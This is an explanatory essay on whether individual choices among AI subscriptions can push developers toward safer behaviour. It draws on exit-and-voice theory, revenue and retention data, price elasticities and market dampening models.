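# Whether individual choices among AI products can influence developers' safety behaviour

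## The question and the steps between a purchase and a safety decision

Suppose a person pays 20 dollars a month for ChatGPT Plus, a subscription to OpenAI's AI assistant, but has come to think that a rival company takes more care over safety and is considering switching. Switching would be simple because OpenAI bills the plan only by the month, according to its help page *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. Anthropic, a rival, charges the same 20 dollars for the cheapest subscription to its assistant, Claude. (Someone else might consider switching from Claude to ChatGPT for the same reasons.) The person partly wants a safer product, and partly hopes that the company losing the subscription or the one gaining it will notice and do more to prevent harm from its AI.

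People have chosen products based on how companies behave for more than a century. In the 1890s, consumer leagues in the United States campaigned over the working conditions behind the goods on sale. The British magazine *Ethical Consumer*, founded in 1989, rated companies on their record on animals, human rights and pollution. Labels on Fairtrade coffee and free-range poultry serve customers with similar concerns. Scholars call the practice ethical consumerism, or political consumerism when the customer's reasons are political. It is often described as dollar voting, because each purchase is treated as a vote on how the seller does business. The practice reached AI companies in 2026, when users left ChatGPT for Claude after OpenAI took a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had walked away from over safety concerns, according to the trade site VKTR.

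A buyer of Fairtrade coffee pays for a known difference in how the coffee was produced, whereas the ChatGPT subscriber is trying to influence decisions the company has not yet made, often about models it has not yet built.

### Who sells AI assistants, and on what terms

A handful of companies supply most of the assistants in use. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 about which assistant they used for each kind of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58 per cent, Google's Gemini of 25 per cent, Claude of 7 per cent and Microsoft's Copilot of 4 per cent. Grok had about 2 per cent, and Meta AI, Perplexity and DeepSeek had less than 1 per cent each. The size of ChatGPT's lead depends on the measure. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the assistant market at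 the end of May, its first time below half, according to *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026). *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, counted website visits in August and found about twice as many for ChatGPT as for Gemini, and six times as many as for Claude.

All the large sellers offer a limited free version. Free users may still bring in money through advertising. When OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT Go* in January 2026, it planned to show advertisements to free users and to subscribers of Go, at 8 dollars a month, but not to subscribers of Plus, at 20 dollars. Heavier users can buy one of three further plans, which cost 100, 200 and 500 dollars a month in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Anthropic's prices are similar. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription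 Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), a price guide with updates to December 2026, lists Pro at 20 dollars a month, Max at 100 and Ultra at 200. Customers can also buy Pro for 200 dollars a year, which saves them 40 dollars but means they decide whether to keep paying once a year instead of every month.

Organisations buy AI products on different terms from individuals. A large firm negotiates its price with OpenAI's sales staff, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists custom legal terms as available to some enterprise customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also treat organisations' data differently. Anthropic, for example, does not train its models on an organisation's conversations by default, whereas an individual subscriber has to opt out. An enterprise customer can therefore write its demands into a contract and raise them with a named person at the developer, while a subscriber has only a settings menu.

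Finally, programmers can rent the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. They pay per token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. According to IntuitionLabs, a million input tokens in December 2026 cost 10 cents on the smallest current Claude model (for shorter prompts) and 8 dollars on the largest. Other companies build products on this access, so a person who uses a travel site's chatbot may be giving business to an AI developer without knowing which one.

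Only a minority of people could therefore do what the Plus subscriber is considering. According to Moore, 4.5 per cent of American consumers paid for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. Some people who use a paid assistant also can't cancel it themselves, because someone else bought the plan. In Zou's survey, 79 per cent of ChatGPT users with paid plans had bought the plan themselves, but only 28 per cent of Copilot's had, and an employer or school had supplied the rest.

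### Three kinds of safety behaviour

A developer's safety behaviour is what it does to prevent harm from its AI. The developer can test a model before release, train it to refuse certain requests, limit who may use it, delay its release, or publish the test results. These measures protect different people, so a customer has more to gain from some than from others.

Some measures protect the user. For example, an assistant playing a character in a story might drop the character and give the number of a crisis line when the user, a teenager, begins to describe a real plan for suicide. The person at risk is the developer's customer or the customer's child, so a parent choosing between two assistants has a selfish reason to prefer the one that does this, just as they would prefer a car with good brakes.

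Other measures protect third parties from misuse. For example, an assistant may refuse to write a fake bank letter telling an elderly customer to confirm a password. This protects the customer, who may never have used an AI product. The safeguard deliberately makes the product less useful to the fraudster, but it can also hinder honest users, such as a bank employee who wants a sample letter for staff training. Few people would subscribe to an assistant because it refuses other users' requests, unless they cared about the people this protects.

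The remaining measures are precautions against severe or catastrophic harm. For example, a developer might find in testing that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and hold the model back for two months while it builds safeguards. The developer's customers notice the wait, but everyone benefits a little from the delay, whether or not they subscribe. A customer who switches to the most careful company is still exposed to whatever the least careful one releases.

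Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller an externality, such as smoke from a factory. Protecting the user mostly benefits the buyer, so even a buyer who cares about nobody else may pay for it. The benefits of preventing misuse and catastrophe are mostly externalities, so a buyer who pays more or accepts a worse product to encourage these protections does so mostly for other people's benefit. The boundaries between these kinds of safety are rough, since a safeguard that stops a model from helping hackers protects strangers from theft and perhaps a country from a long power cut. Still, "the safer developer" is an incomplete description, because a company may handle distressed users better than its rival does but be quicker to release a dangerous model. A customer who switches for one kind of safety may therefore reward neglect of another.

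### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of what dissatisfied customers can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Hirschman applied both ideas to firms, political parties and states, and thought economists had paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit.

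Exit works through competition. When a firm's product gets worse, customers leave, revenue falls, and managers have to find out what went wrong or lose the business. Customers do not need to persuade anybody or even want the firm to improve, and most who leave do not care whether it does. This makes exit powerful, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong and very little about what. Customers who use voice tell managers directly what is wrong, but this takes more effort. Hirschman thought voice mattered most where leaving is impossible or painful, as in a family or a nation, or where people join intending to stay, as in a marriage or a political party.

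An AI subscription is far from that end of the scale. The Plus subscriber can cancel in a few minutes, and voice takes more time than exit. Exit can also be partial, because a dissatisfied customer can shift half of their work to a rival and keep both accounts. About 43 per cent of the users in Zou's survey used different assistants for different tasks, which economists call multihoming.

Hirschman observed that exit and voice can also interfere with each other. A threat to leave gives a complaint its force, but the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the firm then stops hearing from its best-informed critics. Similarly, if an AI company loses its most safety-minded users, the remaining users care less about safety on average.

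His customers were mostly reacting to a product that had become worse for them. The same two words now cover objections to what a company does to other people. The working paper *Exit vs. Voice*, for instance, counts boycotts and selling shares as exit and engaging with the company as voice, and examines how well each makes companies act in a socially desirable way. A boycott here means refusing to buy a product in order to punish its maker, and a buycott means choosing a product in order to reward its maker. Someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus and subscribes to Claude for safety reasons does both. This gives OpenAI a reason to win the customer back and Anthropic a reason to keep doing whatever it believes attracted them.

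### From the purchase to the decision

A purchase can change a developer's safety decision only if five conditions hold. The buyer must know which developer is safer, and enough buyers must act on that knowledge. The resulting loss or gain must reach the developer, and the developer must see the reason for it. Finally, becoming safer must be more profitable for the developer than any other response.

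Buyers first need to know which developers act more safely, because a mistaken buyer rewards a less safe one. A customer can compare the prices of two assistants before buying and the quality of their answers after a week of use, but much of their safety is harder to observe. Economists use the term credence quality for a property that buyers cannot check even after using the product. For example, a coffee drinker cannot taste whether the grower received a fair price. Whether a developer tested a model thoroughly before release is also a credence quality. Whether an assistant responds well to a distressed user is partly one too, since most customers will never be in the situation that would show it. Buyers depend on someone else, such as an inspector, a journalist or a certifying body, to check these qualities for them.

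How many buyers are "enough" has no fixed answer, because it depends on how everybody else reacts. Suppose that a thousand people cancel for reasons of safety and the developer lowers its price to fill the gap. The number of newcomers then depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity that people buy when the price changes by one per cent:

elasticity = (percentage change in quantity) ÷ (percentage change in price)

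If cutting the price by 10 per cent, from 20 dollars to 18, raises the number of subscribers by 15 per cent, the elasticity of demand is −1.5. If the elasticity were −0.2, the same cut would add only 2 per cent. The elasticity of supply, defined in the same way, measures how much sellers change the amount they offer when the price changes. Together, the two elasticities determine how much of a protest's effect remains after other people respond to it.

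The choice must also affect the developer, and it may not do so in the way the user expects. OpenAI warns ChatGPT Pro subscribers that deleting the app does not cancel their plan, so a user who only deletes the app keeps paying. An employee who stops using Copilot at work does not change the employer's contract. A free user who leaves reduces advertising revenue at most. If a paying customer uses more computing power than their 20 dollars covers, then counting only the fee and the computing cost, the developer is better off without that customer.

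A developer that loses revenue when customers leave still has to work out why they left. VKTR's list of reasons users switch assistants includes better performance elsewhere, outages, new prices and usage limits, and distrust of how a company handles data or governs itself. A subscriber who leaves over a safety decision looks the same in the monthly accounts as one who leaves over a slow connection. The developer can tell them apart if people say why they are leaving, if many leave within days of a known event, or if it asks them. Exit therefore needs some voice along with it for the developer to draw the intended conclusion.

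Last comes the developer's own calculation. Let *n* be the number of customers whom a safety measure would win or keep, *m* the yearly profit on each, and *c* the yearly cost of the measure, including sales lost to any delay. The measure pays for itself if *nm* is greater than *c*. That is not sufficient, because the company has other ways to respond, and the measure has to beat the best of them. If *a* is the net gain from that best alternative, the condition is

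*nm* − *c* > *a*

In an invented example, a company is at risk of losing 100,000 subscribers who each pay 20 dollars a month, or 24 million dollars a year in total. If a quarter of that is profit, they are worth 6 million a year. A safety measure that costs 4 million and keeps all of them would leave the company 2 million better off, while an advertising campaign that costs half a million and keeps half of them would leave it 2.5 million better off. The company therefore has a reason to choose the advertising even though the safety measure is profitable. It could also gain more from a price cut, a faster model, a well-publicised promise or a cheap safety measure that customers notice than from a costly safety measure that they do not notice.

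This calculation simplifies by treating the developer as caring only about profit. Managers who already want to delay a risky release may need only some assurance that customers will forgive the delay, so a smaller commercial gain would be enough for them. A company may also change its plans before any customers cancel, provided that it believes many would leave and knows what would drive them away.

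## What customers are worth to AI developers and how readily they leave

How much a developer could lose if individual subscribers left depends on how much of its revenue they provide. That share varies widely, even among companies that sell nearly the same $20 subscription. Individual subscribers provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue and less than a fifth of Anthropic's, while Google earns most of its revenue from advertising.

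### Where the revenue comes from

Consumer subscriptions made up about 75 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 per cent at the beginning of 2026, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of American card payments. These are outside estimates, because OpenAI, a private company, does not publish full accounts. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical study of competition among AI firms, uses a consumer share of 66 per cent for early 2026. On either figure, OpenAI's other sales had been growing faster than its subscriptions.

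Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company had to disclose them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 it earned 13.06 billion dollars from customers who pay by usage and 3.22 billion from subscriptions. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 picked out these numbers in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* ("Having read the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users"). Subscriptions were 20 per cent of revenue, the same share that Egan and colleagues give for Anthropic's consumer sales. But subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy, so individual subscriptions must bring in less than 20 per cent, and Anthropic does not disclose how much less.

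Most of the rest comes from organisations. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent over 100,000 dollars with Anthropic in the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. The five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Even enterprise users who do not use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are worth more than home subscribers, averaging just under 75 dollars a month, as Rijo reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). The heaviest 5 per cent of Claude Code users on the same plan spend about 20 times as much. That is nearly 1,500 dollars a month each, about as much as 75 people on the 20-dollar plan.

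A Gemini subscription matters even less to Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024, about $265 billion of it from advertising. Alphabet groups Gemini subscriptions with YouTube subscriptions, personal storage and devices, so its accounts do not show how much Gemini subscriptions earn. Someone who drops Gemini because of Google's safety record but keeps using its search engine takes away only a small part of their value to the company.

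### What a wave of cancellations would cost

OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Suppose that 100,000 people on the 20-dollar plan cancel:

100,000 × 20 dollars × 12 months = 24 million dollars a year

24 million ÷ 50 billion ≈ 0.05 per cent

If a million subscribers cancel, OpenAI loses 240 million dollars a year, or about 0.5 per cent of its revenue. If consumers still bring in 60 per cent of that revenue, the loss is 0.8 per cent of consumer revenue.

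How much a company is hurt by losing half a per cent of its revenue depends on how fast it is growing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, about 47 per cent more than in the second. At that pace, Anthropic would make up the loss in little more than a day. OpenAI might notice it sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly.

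The same 24 million dollars a year could come from 240 organisations spending 100,000 dollars each. Those organisations would be 2 per cent of the customers of that size in Anthropic's filing, and a few hundred purchasing managers are easier to bring together than 100,000 strangers.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic has committed to about 895 billion dollars of future spending, mostly on computing. Its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic would still owe this money if its revenue fell, so it has reason to watch for signs that many customers might leave. Losing a few matters less, particularly while computing capacity is scarce and other customers are waiting to use it.

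### What a free user is worth

A person who never pays can still be worth something to a developer. The company uses computing power on every answer, and in return it may get advertising income, conversations to train on, a larger user count, and the chance that the person will one day pay.

Advertising matters most to OpenAI, which plans to put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Users' conversations matter to any developer that trains its models on them. Egan and colleagues note that AI companies generally do not train on enterprise customers' data, so consumers are an important source of data for improving the next model. User counts help a company show investors that it is popular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 800 million weekly users at its developer conference in October 2025. 华尔街见闻 observed that Anthropic, by contrast, gave neither user nor subscriber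 numbers in a prospectus of more than 300 pages.

Anthropic treats free use as a way of finding customers. Its accounts list free users' computing under "sales and marketing", along with advertising and payments to business partners. The whole category cost 3.81 billion dollars in the first half of 2026. According to the company's prospectus, Claude has spread largely because programmers and other professionals tried it for themselves and then pressed for it at work. Anthropic warns investors that rivals with stronger consumer products could win these people first. If a programmer leaves Claude for safety reasons, Anthropic could therefore lose a future contract with that programmer's employer. Habits can also spread from work to home. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that 78 per cent of surveyed consumers whose employer supplied an AI tool also used it for personal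 tasks.

Leaving the user count aside, a free user's departure saves the company money when

computing cost > advertising income + value of the data + (chance of paying later × profit if they do)

A hypothetical user's questions cost a company 6 dollars a year to answer. The company earns 2 dollars from showing this person advertisements and values the conversations at 50 cents. There is also a 3 per cent chance that the user will subscribe and bring in 60 dollars of profit, which is worth 1.80 dollars on average. The total is 4.30 dollars, so the company saves 1.70 dollars a year if this person leaves. If the user is a programmer who also has a 1 per cent chance of persuading an employer to sign a contract that brings in 1,000 dollars of profit, that chance adds 10 dollars, and the company instead loses 8.30 dollars when the user leaves.

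A free user who asks a great deal, sees no advertisements and will never pay costs the company money, so it benefits financially if they leave in protest. Some paying customers also cost more than they pay. Anthropic's 200-dollar plan gives programmers 20 times the usage of its basic plan for ten times the price, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*, and someone who uses all of it may be one of these customers. When they leave, the developer still loses the fee, and investors see revenue first.

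### How long paying customers stay

The best evidence on how readily people leave is the study by Egan and colleagues, who used anonymised records of 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The records, from the payments company Fiserv, give the date and amount of each payment along with the consumer's age, income and region, so the researchers could follow the same person from one AI company to another. They could still lose track of someone who pays with several cards. The main analysis therefore uses only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million people, as Nordqvist explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (2026).

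In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of consumers paid at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok. Of all consumers, 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic. People who earned more than 200,000 dollars a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earned less than 50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people. Nearly all paying customers had plans that cost 30 dollars a month or less.

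Only 20 to 45 per cent of new paying customers still had a subscription after a year, depending on the developer. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept 77 per cent of its new paying customers after one month, 65 per cent after three, 55 per cent after six and about 45 per cent after twelve. Anthropic kept about 65, 50, 40 and 30 per cent at the same points, and Google kept just over 20 per cent after a year. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70 per cent in the same data, according to *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026).

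These figures lower the estimated cost of a wave of cancellations, which assumed that everyone who cancelled would otherwise have paid for a full year. If retention falls evenly between the measured points, a new OpenAI subscriber makes between seven and eight monthly payments in the first year, or about 150 dollars instead of 240. If a hundred thousand people who were about to subscribe decided not to, OpenAI would therefore lose about 15 million dollars over the year, not 24 million. Long-standing customers are worth more, because about four in five of the OpenAI subscribers who lasted six months stayed for another six.

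Some customers who leave one developer switch to another. Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who switch over rises by around 25 per cent, and is still 23 per cent above normal a month later. If 8 in every 1,000 of the rival's customers would normally have switched in a month, about 10 would do so after a release. Anthropic's sales also show strong demand for new models. More than 80 per cent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*.

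App-store data give a somewhat different picture. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market and took few users directly from rivals. The University of Maryland's *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, a digest of business research, summarises the study. The two findings are compatible, since a launch can attract many newcomers, most of them free users, and still draw some of a rival's paying customers. But the app data suggest that not every new Claude subscriber is one that OpenAI has lost.

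Customers who subscribe to a new service also do not always cancel their old one. Egan and colleagues found that multihoming, here paying for two or more services at once, was common but had declined as each service became able to do more. A person who once needed one assistant for writing and another for programming may now manage with either.

### How close the choice is

Egan and colleagues built a model of demand to estimate how customers would respond to new prices and products. In the model, each consumer has a taste for each service, and these tastes can be correlated. Having one service can also make a second worth more or less to the consumer.

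Suppose a person values ChatGPT at 25 dollars a month, Claude at 24, and the two together at 32, and each costs 20. This person buys only one, because adding the other would bring just 7 or 8 dollars of extra value, and chooses ChatGPT over a one-dollar difference. The researchers estimate that many consumers are in roughly this position. People differ a great deal in how much they want AI, but much less in which company they want it from. The correlation between consumers' tastes for OpenAI and for Anthropic is 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

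The model also implies that a provider would lose 46 per cent of its demand if it raised its price by 10 per cent, or two dollars a month on a 20-dollar plan. This is a price elasticity of about −4.6.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward safety. A subscriber who would leave over two dollars a month is nearly indifferent between two sellers, so they would also switch over a difference in safety that mattered to them as much. Unfortunately, it would take just as little to bring them back, perhaps a discount or a slightly better model. The study did not measure how customers respond to safety, so it is unknown how many would give up two dollars a month for it.

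The elasticity estimate is also less certain than the retention figures, which come directly from the payment data. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes an article in which Furman, an economist, noted that OpenAI's 20-dollar price had not changed in three years, even as the product improved. Few subscribers in the data can therefore have faced the kind of price rise that the estimate describes, so it probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Furman nevertheless reaches a similar view of the market, arguing that easy switching has forced AI companies to pass their improvements on to users.

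Businesses, the customers who bring in the most money, seem to be less sensitive to price than subscribers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 10 per cent price rise would cut usage among customers who rent models through an API by a little over 10 per cent, a price elasticity just above one in size. Most firms in its data concentrated their usage on one model. The comparison with subscribers is rough, because a firm can buy fewer tokens without leaving its supplier, while a subscriber either pays or does not.

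Card records do not cover free users or enterprise accounts, and they may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, as Faisal notes. A customer who stops paying OpenAI by card and subscribes again through an iPhone would appear to have left, which would make retention seem lower than it is. The data also end in April 2026, before the current generation of models. Vincent Yao, one of the researchers, is a paid consultant to Fiserv but states that the company did not direct the study.

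### Subscribers who stay out of habit

Payment data from PNC, an American bank, seem at first to contradict the low retention rates. PNC found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. PNC's economists took this as a sign that people were finding lasting value in the services, not just trying them for a month or two.

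The two sources' findings are closer than their descriptions suggest. In the card study, OpenAI still had 55 per cent of its new customers after six months, which is roughly consistent with a typical subscription of about seven months. "Stickier" compares AI subscriptions with those of an earlier period, while Egan and colleagues compare them with Netflix. PNC also found that the share of households paying for AI had risen by about 155 per cent in a year, so many subscriptions must have been new, and the average length of new subscriptions so far understates how long they will last.

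Customers sometimes keep a subscription without deciding to. The economists Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney showed this in *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), using card data on ten popular services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the customer has to enter the new number to keep a subscription. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced, which suggests that many people had been paying for something they no longer wanted, because a new card would make little difference to subscribers who weighed the service each month. They estimated that this inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, depending on the service.

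None of the ten was an AI assistant, and the low retention at AI companies suggests that they have fewer forgetful subscribers. Some must still exist, and they weaken consumer pressure in two ways. They do not react to news about a developer's safety because they are not thinking about the subscription. They also cost almost nothing to serve, so the company can lose several heavy users for each forgetful one it keeps and still be better off financially. AI agents may reduce the number of forgetful subscribers, since agents with access to a person's inbox and payment accounts can already find and cancel unused subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026).

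### Why a cancellation does not reveal its reason

Suppose a company has 20 million subscribers and normally loses 5 per cent of them, or a million people, each month. If another 100,000 cancel in protest over a month, cancellations rise by a tenth. A rival's new model or the end of the university year could easily cause the same increase. If the 100,000 all cancel within three days, in which the company would normally lose about 100,000 subscribers, cancellations double and managers will look for the cause in that week's news.

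The number of people paying Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026. Kitson attributes this to the release of Claude 4.6 in February, but users were also leaving ChatGPT during those months over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The payments do not show which mattered more, and some customers may have had both reasons. An executive who prefers to credit the product rather than the protest can therefore do so without contradicting the data.

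The slowdown in Anthropic's growth a few months later was just as hard to explain. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the company's prospectus, lists several possible causes: users disliked some of the new Claude models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Anthropic's Fable model had problems over how long the company keeps customers' data, and demand may be lower in summer. Only the data problem concerns the company's conduct. Total revenue doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

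Companies can use finer measures than this, but the ones they choose may leave protesters out. Anthropic's main gauge of loyalty is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. In September it was about 900 per cent, meaning that these customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Anthropic excludes individual Pro and Max subscribers because, it says, a fixed monthly fee cannot show whether spending is growing or shrinking. Cancellations by those subscribers, in protest or otherwise, therefore do not affect the figure.

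### Many worried people, few paying ones

AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Few of these people have a subscription to cancel. Moore's later and higher estimate is that 4.5 per cent of consumers pay. Even on that estimate, if payers were as likely as everyone else to think that AI is moving too fast, only about 3 per cent of consumers would both pay and hold that view. The true share may be lower, since people who dislike a technology are less likely to buy it. Many more people use the free versions. Emarketer, a research firm, forecast that 36.6 per cent of American internet users would use ChatGPT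 in 2026 and 27.4 per cent would use Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Free users can also leave, but a developer may lose little when they do.

Most users would not need much money to give up AI chatbots temporarily. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked Americans how much they would need to go without all AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median answer was $11.40. The mean was $124.50 because a minority wanted far more. Switching to a rival should take less compensation, since the user would still have a chatbot.

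So the difficulty of leaving does not explain why few worried customers have switched. Part of the reason may be what they are worried about. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development in general, and someone who thinks every developer is moving too fast has no reason to prefer one 20-dollar subscription to another. They could cancel and not subscribe elsewhere, but the company would see only that another customer had stopped paying.

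## How much one person's choice changes the total

A person who cancels an AI subscription and buys no other cuts their own paid use to zero, but total use falls by less if the cancellation makes AI slightly cheaper or easier to get for everyone else. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) calls this offsetting effect dampening and shows that it matters even when one buyer's effect on the price is far too small to notice.

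### How other buyers offset a cut

*When markets dampen good intentions* (Andre, 2025) gives the simple example of air travel. If someone stops flying to help the climate, airlines can lower fares to fill the empty seat, and the lower fare attracts a passenger who would otherwise have stayed at home. The number of flights still falls, but by less than the traveller intended.

Kaufmann and colleagues' model has one concerned buyer, *I* other buyers and *I* sellers. At a price *p*, each of the other buyers wants a quantity *D*(*p*) and each seller offers a quantity *S*(*p*). If the concerned buyer takes a quantity *c*, the price settles where total demand equals total supply:

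*c* + *I* × *D*(*p*) = *I* × *S*(*p*)

Let *D*′ and *S*′ be the changes in each buyer's demand and each seller's supply when the price rises by a small unit. *D*′ is negative because people buy less at higher prices. When the concerned buyer changes *c* slightly, the price changes by

d*p*/d*c* = 1 ÷ [*I* × (*S*′ − *D*′)]

for each unit of the change. This shrinks towards zero as the market grows. But the total quantity sold is *I* × *S*(*p*), and it changes by

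*I* × *S*′ × d*p*/d*c* = *S*′ ÷ (*S*′ − *D*′)

The number of buyers, *I*, cancels out. With a million other buyers, the price moves a millionth as far as it would with one, but a million people respond to it, so their combined response is just as large.

In a large market, the same result can be written with elasticities, ignoring the minus sign on the elasticity of demand:

share of the cut that remains = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

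Egan and colleagues' model of AI subscriptions implies a demand elasticity of about 4.6. The two supply elasticities below are only illustrative. If sellers can hardly change how much they offer, the elasticity of supply might be 0.2:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 4.6) ≈ 0.04

If they can expand and contract easily, it might be 5:

5 ÷ (5 + 4.6) ≈ 0.52

Someone who asks 100 fewer questions a month would therefore reduce the total by about 4 questions in the first case and 52 in the second.

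The demand elasticity of 4.6 is for a single provider, and it is high partly because customers can switch to a rival. Demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price, so a larger share of any cut in total AI use should remain. With a demand elasticity of 1, for example, about 17 and 83 per cent of the cut would remain under the same two supply elasticities.

Real companies also change their prices rarely and in steps. OpenAI, for example, has long kept its 20-dollar price. Kaufmann and colleagues expect their result to hold even so. A single buyer would then have a tiny chance of causing a noticeable price change, rather than always causing a tiny one, and all the other buyers would respond to that change if it happened.

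### When computing capacity is scarce

AI developers often change how much a subscriber may use without changing the price. OpenAI dropped a five-hour usage cap for Plus subscribers in summer 2026 and restored it in late August for two products, Work and Codex, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints.

Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers because demand for its new model, Astra, had exceeded its capacity, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their accounts. The company had also paused sign-ups for Plus in November 2023. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, but demand exceeded that too.

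When capacity is this tight, other people can use the computing that a departing customer frees. Suppose a small provider can answer 1,000 questions a day and has 100 subscribers, who each pay 20 dollars a month and use their full allowance of 10 questions a day. If five cancel in protest, the provider could raise the allowance of the remaining 95 to about 10.5 questions, which would keep its computers as busy as before but reduce its monthly revenue from 2,000 dollars to 1,900. If people were waiting to join, it could admit five of them and lose no revenue. Or it could cut the price for everyone by about 23 cents, which at an elasticity of 4.6 would attract five new subscribers and bring in 1,977 dollars.

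Total use is the same in all three cases, but the protest costs the provider 100 dollars, nothing or 23 dollars a month. A protester who wants to put financial pressure on the provider has therefore succeeded in two cases, while one who objects to AI being used at all has achieved nothing in any of them.

The two effects can even move in opposite directions. It follows from Kaufmann and colleagues' equations that for each dollar of purchases a buyer withholds, the sellers together lose a profit of

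1 dollar ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With the elasticities used above, that is about 21 cents when supply is scarce and 10 cents when it is flexible. Sellers who cannot easily reduce their output have to accept a lower price for nearly all of it, while flexible sellers can save money by producing less. Scarcity therefore weakens a boycott's effect on use but can strengthen its effect on profit, unless other customers are queuing to pay the full price.

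Over several years, developers can change how much computing capacity they build. OpenAI has arranged for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom, according to Osmonbekov. If losing customers made the company expect less demand, it might order less next time, and more of the original drop in use would then last. It could also use the spare capacity to train its next model sooner, which a customer who left over safety might object to even more than other people asking extra questions.

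### Switching to the safer product

Many people would want to switch to a safer assistant rather than give up AI. Kaufmann and colleagues also model this choice, using a clean product and a dirty one that are equally useful. Each person buys exactly one unit, clean or dirty, and sellers of both offer more when the price is higher. The model always has an equilibrium in which the two products cost the same and even buyers who care about the harm have no reason to prefer the clean one.

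Suppose a market has 100 buyers, and sellers offer 40 clean units and 60 dirty ones at the current price. One concerned buyer switches from dirty to clean. Now 41 people want the 40 clean units, so the price of clean units rises slightly and the price of dirty ones falls slightly. A buyer who cares only about price then switches from clean to dirty, and the sellers still sell 40 clean units and 60 dirty ones. A concerned buyer who expects this gains nothing by paying extra, and so buys whichever product is cheaper.

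The clean product then sells for no higher price, so its makers have no commercial reason to develop cleaner technology. An observer would also see people buying on price alone and might wrongly conclude that they do not care about the harm.

This is the only equilibrium if the two products differ little in the harm they cause, or if clean production is hard enough to expand. If the products differ a lot in harm, there can be another equilibrium in which the clean product costs more and the most concerned buyers choose it anyway. Their switching then has some effect because it is only partly offset.

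Using more of the clean product can even increase the harm. Andre gives the example of green electricity, whose supply is fixed in the short run. When one household uses more of it, others have to use less, and some switch to dirtier electricity. Similarly, if Anthropic were short of computing power, a heavy user who moved to Claude might cause the company to tighten its usage limits, and another customer might leave for ChatGPT.

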